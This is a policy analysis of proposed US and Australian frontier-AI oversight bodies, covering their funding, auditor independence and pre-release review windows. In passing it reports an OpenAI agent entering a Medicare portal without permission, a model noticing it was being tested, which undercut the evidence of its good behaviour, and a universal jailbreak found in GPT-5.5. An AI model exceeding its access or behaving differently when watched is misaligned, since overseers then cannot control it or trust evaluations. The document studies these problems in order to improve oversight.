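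A government agency could demand things that a private body has to negotiate for. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes such an agency in 16 short notes, which Sunstein calls preliminary, incomplete and tentative. Under President Obama, he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

Sunstein compares two existing agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has several members and a chair, and Congress created it to be independent of the president. The Environmental Protection Agency has a single head and is part of the executive branch. Sunstein prefers the first model, with five members and a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings more perspectives to the agency's leadership. He would also like the agency to be independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks the Supreme Court's recent decisions probably rule that out. As a substitute,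 the president could publicly promise to remove members only for cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

The commission might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and public versions. After that it could investigate, require regular reports from companies, make rules and impose civil penalties, subject to court review. It would work with similar bodies abroad and might have to consult the Secretaries of State and Defense in some cases.

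The commission's investigative power addresses the access problem more directly than anything else in the three designs. Agencies with such powers can usually issue demands that a court will enforce, so the commission would not need a company's consent. Congress would have to state clearly that the power covers unreleased models as well as documents.

Sunstein would also allow emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats". This is much broader than Anthropic's draft bill, which requires a danger to be both imminent and catastrophic. Sunstein's standard would cover the virus-planning model even though an attack was a year away. He would "probably" let courts review such orders, a safeguard that Anthropic lacked in June.

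Sunstein leaves open whether the law should make AI companies fund the commission and whether the commission should license models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, licenses reactors and recovers most of its costs through fees. Without licensing, Sunstein's commission would resemble an investigator with emergency powers more than a pre-release examiner. He sets no review window, and he discusses how to handle secret test results only in connection with the first report.

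Speed would be another difficulty. To make an ordinary rule, a federal agency must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones, which often takes more than a year. Hassabis, however, wants to renew tests every quarter. The commission could match that schedule only if its rules set general duties and left the tests to technical staff.

### Gadinis's written standard and auditors

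Doubts about an independent agency have led some lawyers to look outside the government. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, argues that an independent agency is no longer an option after the Court's June ruling. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, starts from a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

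Gadinis reads the post as a warning about any federal regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency was in place, Senator Thune wanted an office that could block releases, and the Treasury wanted a FINRA-style body. Gadinis argues that each plan gives final authority to an official whom the president can fire at will. He says the Treasury's body would report to a Treasury official, not to the SEC as reported in July.

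The treatment of Anthropic in June supports his worry about political control, but a private system would leave the government's existing powers in place. Commerce could still have used export controls against Fable 5. Anthropic would at least have had an outside audit to show officials, the courts and the public.

His alternative builds on procedures that companies already have. Google DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive use since 2019, and in one case refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. METR spent a month in the spring with unreleased models from four developers at once. Gadinis argues that the European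 Union copied the companies' system almost intact in its AI Act.

These examples show that companies can run serious internal reviews, but they are favourable examples, and a count of cases is weak evidence of how often a review stops a profitable product. Gadinis accepts the central weakness, that nobody independent checks whether the process happened. He also gives little weight to charters, because OpenAI's nonprofit board failed as a check on Altman. He wants a written standard that developers must meet, and auditors to verify that each developer has met it.

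He takes accounting as his model. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in London. He describes the committee as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009 but no control over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards.

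*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) drew on other fields to warn that separate national audit rules were likely to overlap badly. A common standard would reduce this problem and give auditors stricter requirements to check than a developer's own safety policy.

On this comparison, SAFA would be at the 1973 stage. The accounting club reformed because it wanted the SEC's recognition, and an AI standards board would need similar pressure. That pressure could come from states that require audits, foreign regulators or large government customers. If it came from the SEC, an agency under presidential control would again have influence, though more over the standard-setter than over any particular model.

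Accounting standards also have a simpler purpose, because they govern how a company reports a loss but don't limit how large the loss may be. An AI standard used to decide which models developers should hold back would have to set limits on danger. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* supports private verification but would leave elected and accountable institutions to decide how safe models must be. That division is sensible, but it again relies on the officials whom Gadinis distrusts.

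The 2001 reform made the standard-setters independent but left companies paying their auditors. An article in Tech Policy Press cites research showing that such incentives biased financial auditors' findings towards management. Desai (2026), whose company sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the AI auditors. Congress answered that question for accounting after the Enron scandal by creating an oversight board under the SEC, so a complete copy of the accounting system would include federal supervision.

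Accounting offers a useful precedent for giving auditors access to company records. A company that hides records from its auditor cannot get a clean opinion, and the SEC requires listed companies to file audited accounts. An AI auditor would have similar leverage if a developer needed a clean report to sell its models. Financial auditors publish an opinion while keeping their working papers confidential, but they have no routine procedure for a finding that could help someone attack a power grid.

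Slow rule-making is another problem. The US accounting board took about ten years to replace its rule on leases. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An AI board could write lasting requirements for access and record-keeping, but it would have to revise the technical tests much more often.

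### Australia's proposed regulator

Australia plans to make outside assessment a condition for frontier AI companies to operate in the country. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator for these companies on November 10 (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal without permission. OpenAI reported it three months later in an email to a generic public inbox (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026).

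Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, report incidents, permit independent assessments, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The requirement to permit assessments would give outsiders a legal claim to access, which SAFA cannot offer. But the government has not said who would do the assessments or whether they would take place before release. It has not announced a source of funding, a review window or a governing board either.

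The regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set the penalty amounts or a date for the bill, and that more details would follow consultation. In its July *Australian AI Update*, White & Case had expected legislation in early 2027.

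Australia's main leverage is access to its market, which is small compared with that of the United States. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if the country joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wants Australia to attract the computing used to train models, which would give developers more to lose by leaving.

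## Who pays for oversight

Most of the American designs are as vague about money as Australia's.

| Design | Source of money | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary review | Agencies' existing budgets | Amount not stated |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Taxpayers fund CAISI; large developers hire their own auditors | Amount not stated; payer of the CAISI-certified technical assessors not stated |
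| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Developers pay the evaluators they choose; the framework suggests government money or a common industry fund as alternatives | Framework leaves the choice to legislators |
| Hassabis's Standards Body | "Likely mostly" industry | Amount, shares, and whether payment is compulsory not stated |
| SAFA | Not stated | Budget, shares and right to stop paying not stated |
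| FRONTIER Act | A fee on large developers, for registration costs only | Rest of the new office's budget not stated; payer of the licensed evaluators not stated |
| Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy | Money from outside the industry for specifications; company money for shared infrastructure | Source of the outside money not stated; payer of the evaluators not stated |
| Sunstein's commission | Undecided | Whether companies must pay left open |
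| New York's RAISE Act | A levy on large developers | Formula for dividing the cost not stated |
| Australia's regulator | Not stated | Everything |

The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act was more specific. It proposed $100 million a year for CAISI and fees to recover its costs. Thomas's plan was also more specific and would charge companies that sell computing power. Fortune (2026) took Hassabis to mean that the leading AI laboratories would pay, but he wrote only "industry", which could include chipmakers and cloud companies. If they contributed, the Standards Body would depend less on the developers it examined.

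### Five ways to pay

Oversight can be funded by a public budget, a levy, voluntary dues, a fee paid to an evaluator the developer has chosen, or a pooled fund. In a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account, and whoever runs the account assigns and pays the evaluators. This protects evaluators from financial pressure by the particular developers they examine, but the fund can still run short if a large developer stops contributing, unless contributions are compulsory. No design in the table commits to a compulsory pool with assigned evaluators.

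### What one company's withdrawal would cost

Suppose an oversight body costs $400 million a year, and five developers pay for it in proportion to their revenue. If the largest has $90 billion in revenue, 45% of the combined total, it pays $180 million. That is 0.2% of its revenue and nearly half of the body's budget.

If the money comes from voluntary dues, the market leader can resign after a critical report and leave the body with $220 million, a 45% cut. If the body has committed $120 million a year to computing contracts, the money for staff and everything else falls by a larger share, from $280 million to $100 million. The other four developers could make up the difference, but their bills would rise by 82%. One that had been paying $60 million would owe about $109 million while the market leader paid nothing and escaped examination, so it might well resign too.

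If the money comes from a levy, the company still owes $180 million after it stops cooperating. It might refuse to pay and go to court, so the body would need a reserve. With $200 million, it could replace the missing share for 13 months. Once the government collected the debt, the body would have lost only legal fees.

The company could lobby the legislature to reduce the levy, but it would have to persuade a majority of legislators, probably in public, whereas it could resign from a voluntary body by sending one letter. A notice period would narrow the difference. With two years' notice, the body would collect another $360 million before its largest member left, if the contract were enforceable.

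### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to pay examiners comes from pollution control. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which made four changes:

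- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees, which was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

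Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the pool paid them, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement. Pollution at plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants.

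Gujarat's old system had safeguards that several AI proposals rely on. The regulator certified audit teams, reviewed their certification every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing and revocation, and Khan suggested rotation for the auditors in OpenAI's plan. In Gujarat these rules did not stop auditors from competing to be lenient, partly because the regulator rarely checked their work. Licensing alone is weak protection, though a more active licensing office might do better.

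Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks their readings. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors can't afford to do the work. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and the average payment rose by only 21,000. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped independently.

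Rechecks and random assignment would be harder to use for AI evaluation than for pollution measurement. A second team can sample the same chimney within days and expect a similar number, but two competent AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could therefore reward conformity. Rechecks would work better for tests with clear outcomes, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network, and the developer would have to keep the tested version available. Random assignment would be harder with few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas a new AI licensing office might begin with two or three.

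Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them, with sanctions as severe as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. Better-paid and better-chosen AI evaluators would do more good under a law that gave someone the power to act on their findings. OpenAI's blueprint does not give anyone that power.

The new system proved practical as permanent policy. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the research, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, preset fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not put them into force until January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* attributes the reform to the experiment's results.

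### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Companies that sell bonds usually pay for the ratings that investors use to judge those bonds. Duflo and colleagues summarise two 2011 studies of the resulting conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one rating agency that assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

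Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. A 2012 study by Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. Standard & Poor's had given lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, but the difference disappeared once issuers paid. Its ratings rose mainly for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit.

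None of these studies assigned the payer at random. A higher rating is also not necessarily wrong, since Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before 1974. But the later downgrades in Griffin and Tang's study suggest that at least some commercially influenced ratings were too generous. The findings are also consistent with those from Gujarat, where the researchers did control who paid.

The ratings industry also tried a rule similar to the ban on result-dependent fees in Anthropic's draft bill. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay them upfront. The agreement had the same weakness as the ban, since an agency that gave an unwelcome rating could still lose the work of rating the issuer's next bond. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of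 third-party auditors.

### FINRA's fees and fines

FINRA raises far more money than any of the AI proposals mention. The figures below come from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) and include its subsidiaries.

| Source of income, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from member firms, after $150 million in rebates | $990.9 million |
| Charges for services such as registrations and examinations | $386.5 million |
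| Contract work, mainly for exchanges and a shared trading database | $285.6 million |
| Fines and other income | $77.6 million |
| Interest, dividends and investment gains | $222.2 million |

FINRA bases its regulatory fees on set measures, including a firm's income, trading activity, staff and number of branches. It has to file any new or changed fee with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. FINRA therefore cannot quietly charge a difficult member more or a friendly one less.

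FINRA has about 3,200 members. Its regulatory fees average about $310,000 per member, although large firms pay much more than small ones. A frontier AI body might have five paying members. Even with FINRA's fee schedule, it would lack the independence that comes from having thousands of payers, so it would need compulsory payment more than FINRA does.

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. That was about 4% of its revenue before investment returns. The board can spend fines only on approved purposes, such as investor education and capital projects, and $84.9 million of spending qualified that year. FINRA (2026) sets no revenue targets for fines and assumes no fine money for capital projects in its 2026 budget. These rules reduce the temptation to punish firms in order to pay salaries. An AI body funded by dues would be tempted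 to go easy on its members, since a heavy fine might drive away one that pays much more in dues.

FINRA can also collect more than it needs. Barnes's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* reports that the larger of FINRA's two recent rebates followed an increase in fees. FINRA attributed its surplus to heavier trading and higher industry revenue, both of which automatically increase its income. Its reserves would help in a bad year. Their 8.8% gain in 2025 suggests that they totaled roughly $2.5 billion, more than a year's expenses.

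Over about 15 years, FINRA's revenue grew only half as fast as its members' revenue. FINRA may have become more efficient, or its board, which includes industry members, may have preferred low fees. Its accounts do not show which. A similar lag would be worrying for an AI oversight body, because testing gets more expensive as models become more capable. A levy set as a percentage of developers' revenue would keep pace with the industry better than a fixed sum, although a legislature might object to a budget that grew without its approval.

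### Fees at the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges companies for reviewing their drugs. Congress authorised the fees in 1992 because companies and patients were waiting too long for decisions. A company now pays more than $4 million for an application that includes clinical data, even if the FDA rejects the drug. Fees cover roughly two thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. To stop the fees from replacing public money, Congress allows the FDA to collect them only while its ordinary appropriation stays above a minimum.

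A drug company cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator, so the FDA does not have the problem that Gujarat's auditors had. But the industry as a whole has a good deal of power over the FDA's budget, even though an individual company has little. The agency's authority to charge fees expires every five years, and before each renewal it negotiates with the industry over what the money will achieve, including how quickly it will review applications. If Congress let the fees lapse, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers.

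The fees' effect on drug safety is hard to isolate. In 2002, Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, compared new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began with those approved in the eight years after. The share later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from about 3.1% to about 3.5%. That difference amounts to very few drugs, and medical practice and the kinds of drugs under review also changed. The figures do not show that the fees made the FDA careless, though the fees may have had a small effect.

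The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, apart from some work that Congress excludes. It charges more than $300 an hour for reviewing applications and inspecting plants, plus an annual fee of about $5 million for each operating reactor. Congress still decides the commission's budget every year, and the fees repay the Treasury, so a reactor owner cannot reduce that budget by withholding payment.

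Under this arrangement, when reactors close, the remaining ones have to cover more of the common costs, and in 2019 Congress limited the annual fee per reactor. The same problem would be much worse for an AI levy with only five payers, because the departure of one large developer could nearly double the others' bills. Hourly charges also make a careful review more expensive for the applicant, which is hardest on new companies. Congress has since reduced the hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors. Under a revenue-based levy, a startup would not pay more if its model needed extra testing.

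Compulsory fees do not guarantee a strict regulator. The commission's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of 2001 so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the staff let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had no control over the commission's budget, but the commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

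### New York's levy on large developers

New York has already imposed a levy on frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, requires those with at least $500 million in annual revenue to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. The money will support a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

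The law does not define "pro rata" or limit the total cost. If the office cost $20 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe $4 million, which is 0.67% of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue. If they paid in proportion to revenue and the largest accounted for 45% of their combined revenue, it would owe $9 million and the small company would owe very little. A revenue formula would most benefit the smallest companies above the threshold. The office can choose the formula through its rules.

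The office can charge a developer that doesn't pay a penalty equal to what it owes. The law's daily fine of $1,000 applies to missing or false disclosure statements, not to late payment. Neither sum would worry a company with billions in revenue, but a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share. Leaving the New York market would cost much more than the levy, so this condition gives developers a stronger reason to pay than the penalties do.

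The levy has not yet taken effect, so nobody knows how well it will work. It will pay for receiving reports, making rules and monitoring compliance, which are much cheaper than testing models. A federal law that displaced New York's frontier rules would reduce the work the levy is supposed to fund.

### Industry money and the safeguards against dependence

Hassabis wants industry money because specialists and computing are expensive. Thomas's benchmark for a very good AI engineer is about $1 million a year, so hiring 100 would use up everything the June draft authorised for CAISI and leave nothing for computing. Industry money can also protect an overseer from government shutdowns and from an administration that wants to cut its funding, but only if the overseer can spend the money without a new appropriation, as FINRA can with its fees and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cannot.

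It also seems fair for developers to pay, since their products create the need for testing and they can afford it. In the $400 million example, even the largest share was a tiny part of the company's revenue. However, an overseer's survival can depend on a sum too small to matter to the developer.

Voluntary contributions have so far been much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which began in October 2023 and gives grants for independent safety research, totals just over $10 million. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It would pay for about nine days of an oversight body that cost $400 million a year. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until the companies' own Forum took over, after Meridian announced that it was closing. The fund was never meant to act as a regulator, but it gives little reason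 to expect companies to finance one voluntarily.

The best-supported safeguard is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators, and to check a sample of the evaluators' work. A randomised trial in Gujarat supports this combination. The evidence for a compulsory levy comes from the records of FINRA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which show that an industry can reliably fund its overseer for decades, but not that the overseer will be strict. Large reserves, multi-year funding commitments and limits on how an overseer spends fines are all sensible ways to reduce financial pressure, but none has comparable experimental support.

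The plan by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy to keep all industry money out of safety specifications has also not been tested directly. It would protect the people who decide how much danger is acceptable. Gujarat's reform did not need to do this because the law had already set the pollution limits. A charity or an ordinary public budget could fund the relatively inexpensive work of setting safety specifications, while a levy could pay for the staff and computers needed to run the tests.

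Congress could add most of Gujarat's package to the FRONTIER Act without creating another agency. The bill already provides for a licensing office and lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, which could serve as random rechecks. Congress would have to let that office assign evaluators, collect a levy from the largest developers and pay the evaluators at a fixed rate. If the evaluations cost $50 million a year, repeating a fifth of them would add about $10 million. The office could start assigning evaluators when only a few were licensed, as long as it excluded any with ties to the developer under review.

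## How long a review should last

Even evaluators with secure funding need enough time with a model. Only two of the proposals specify how many days a pre-release review should last, and none guarantees a minimum.

| Proposal | Review window | Starting point | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary review | Up to 30 days | Before release to trusted partners | No rule, so the developer may release |
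| Hassabis's Standards Body, voluntary stage | Up to 30 days | Before release | No rule, so the developer may release |
| Hassabis's Standards Body, compulsory stage | Not stated | Before release in the US market | The model presumably waits |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A legal deadline of unstated length | Not stated | The developer may release without penalty |
| Anthropic's framework | None, but the evaluator must have "sufficient time" | Risk reports at least every six months | The developer may release, and an agency may act afterwards |
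| Anthropic's draft bill | None | Periodic evaluations | The developer may release unless a court forbids it |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Evaluator's reports at least every six months | The developer may release unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |
| Amodei's speed limit on AI that improves AI | 60 to 90 days | Before a new model helps to improve its successor | A fixed wait, whatever the evaluators have finished |
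| SAFA; Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy; Sunstein; Australia | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### A maximum but no minimum

The White House order sets a maximum of "up to 30 days". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted to cut the rejected May draft's maximum from 90 days to 14. None of the three limits includes a minimum, so under any of them a developer could hand over a model on Friday, release it to partners on Monday and still comply.

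A useful minimum would also have to specify when the review period begins. Suppose a developer gives testers a model on August 2 for release on September 1, then retrains it on August 20 because it refuses too many harmless requests. The testers would have only 12 of the 30 days to examine the version that customers will use. A rule could require, for example, 14 days of working access to the version the developer intends to release, and restart that period after any substantial change.

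### Internal use and later updates

A review period counted back from a model's release can begin after the developer has started using the model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that the period while only the developer has the model lasts weeks or months, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public announcement. A 30-day review ending on the day of the announcement would have begun at least 12 days after employees started using the model.

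The White House order lets developers ask whether a model "under development" qualifies for review, but the access period depends on a planned release. Hassabis also ties his review to release, so neither plan would cover a model that a company used only internally. OpenAI leaves internal models to periodic assessments. Anthropic would include them in the six-monthly risk reports only if they are substantially riskier than the models it sells. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest, because the licensed evaluator's duties apply equally to internal use and public release.

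Updates cause a similar problem. A developer could submit a model that has no internet access, pass the review, and add internet access a week later. Hassabis wants developers to fix critical vulnerabilities found after release, but he proposes no rule for new versions. OpenAI wants Congress to set thresholds for a fresh evaluation but doesn't suggest any.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework have more definite triggers. The Act, a U.S. House bill, would require a developer to publish a new report when it significantly changes how it deploys a model in a way that calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's examples include releasing the weights and letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Anthropic would require a new system card when a developer materially weakens a model's safeguards, even if the model is no more capable. A good law would include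 both triggers, though neither gives outsiders any time to review a change before it reaches users.

### How many models would be under review at once

The average number of models under review equals the release rate multiplied by the review time, a relationship that queueing theorists call Little's law. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. If each of the four had needed 30 days, the calculation would be:

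4 models ÷ 49 days × 30 days ≈ 2.4 models under review

If five developers kept up that pace, reviewers would be reviewing about 12 models at any time. They would have about 37 under the May draft's 90-day review, and about six under a 14-day review. These are high estimates, since some releases are smaller or cheaper versions of models that reviewers have already seen.

CAISI has worked much more slowly than that. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its predecessor and the British institute had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in October 2024. If CAISI did most of its evaluations after that, it averaged slightly more than two a month, while five fast developers would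 submit 12.

If reviewers could handle eight models at once and each review took 30 days, they would finish eight a month. With 12 arriving each month, the backlog would grow by about four models a month. After six months, about 25 models would be waiting, and a new arrival would wait about three months for its review to start.

The queue would form if models had to wait for their reviews to finish, and the shortage of staff would then hurt developers. Under OpenAI's default release rule there would be no queue, but the shortage would hurt the public, because about a third of the models would go out without a finished review.

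Examining most models only briefly could shorten the queue. Anthropic's *Third-party testing*, an earlier policy essay, proposes a very fast automated screen, with a thorough test led by human experts only for models in which the screen finds possible problems. If the screen took three days and sent a quarter of models on to a 30-day test, the average review would last 10.5 days, and the five developers would have about four models under review instead of 12. But Anthropic wants the screen to err towards raising false alarms, and frontier models are the most likely to trigger it. If it flagged three quarters of them, about ten would still be under review.

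Reviewers also have to keep up with improvements in the models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026 it estimated that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by about 20% in 30 days and nearly 80% in 90. It more than triples in six months, so an evaluator who reports every six months could have a last report that describes models much weaker than those the developer now has. Anthropic allows for this by suggesting more frequent reports if progress speeds up.

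### How long evaluators have actually had

Reviews described in published accounts from 2025 and 2026 lasted from days to about a month. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. METR had about three weeks to test o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, and described this as "a relatively short time". It used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and expected that more effort would have produced better performance. Its results may therefore have understated what o3 could do.

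Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had even less time with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received an early version on January 24, 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5, 12 days after Apollo first received it. Apollo found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave outside one. Apollo gave no formal assessment because designing experiments to get round this problem would have taken significant time.

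Britain's AI Security Institute needed about six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that defeated the safeguards across all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Lack of time was not the main difficulty, and a longer review would have helped only if it had included a test of the corrected version.

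In other cases, outside evaluators had no access before release, or lost it for a while. Google told Time magazine in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after the public release. In 2026, after incidents during cybersecurity tests of its Claude models, Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them with stricter requirements for the testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The pause may have been prudent, but it would have used up the evaluators' time under a fixed review period that ended in automatic release. A statute would need to pause the review period when a developer suspends access, even for a good reason.

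Government testers seldom publish the number of days they had. In the account of the 2024 Claude test that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the only description of the timing is "a limited period of pre-deployment access". METR had a month with unreleased models from four developers in spring 2026, so longer access is possible when companies agree to it. If evaluators always published their start date, the version they tested and the tests they had to leave out, legislators could base the length of a review on evidence instead of bargaining between 14 and 90 days.

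### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The 1992 law that introduced the FDA's fees came with target dates. The FDA aimed to decide on most ordinary applications within 12 months, later ten, and on priority drugs within six. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines.

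Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as those of drugs approved at other times, and their odds of receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8.

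FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis found no significant link. The authors revised their data and stood by their main conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. They thought evidence from FDA advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

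These studies were not randomised trials, so the difficulty of an application could explain both why its review ran up to the deadline and why the drug later had problems. But difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because drugs approved after the deadline took longer still, and the 2008 study included them in the comparison group, which had fewer problems. A rushed final stage is a plausible explanation, though the size of the effect remains doubtful.

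The FDA's experience is especially relevant to Hassabis's compulsory stage, where an AI model would presumably stay off the market until the Standards Body passed it. A drug also stays off the market if the FDA misses its target, yet the FDA still appears to have hurried. Reviewers under OpenAI's rule would have no power to approve models, but they might still publish a thin evaluation on the last day to avoid admitting that they had not finished.

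Two features of drug review would help in either case. The FDA can extend its target date by three months when a company submits a major amendment late in the process. It can also answer on time by declining to approve the drug in its present form and listing what is missing. An AI reviewer with a similar option could report on day 30 that it had tested a model's hacking ability but not its biological knowledge. This would be more useful than giving no answer, and more honest than passing a model that had been only partly tested.

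### Sacks's objection: queues and China

David Sacks thinks a regulator of this kind would leave new models stuck in long queues. He also thinks it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", because China would not adopt the same rules. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the August exchange with Amodei in which Sacks made this argument and added that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise.

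The queue arithmetic supports the first half of the objection if review is compulsory and the reviewers are short of staff. The second half depends largely on whether the queue keeps growing. A reliable 30-day review delays each release by up to a month, but the developer can train its next model in the meantime, so the delays need not add up. An American company that would have been six months ahead of a Chinese rival would be five months ahead in what it sells, both this year and next. A growing queue is much worse, because each model waits longer than the one before. Even a steady delay could slow development somewhat, because the developer loses sales and experience with users.

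Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content. This rebuts the claim that only America regulates AI, but not the claim about delay, because China could still refuse to copy a pre-release review. He also notes that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. Kahn adds that Congress could exempt models built for national security, though he thinks that would probably be a bad idea.

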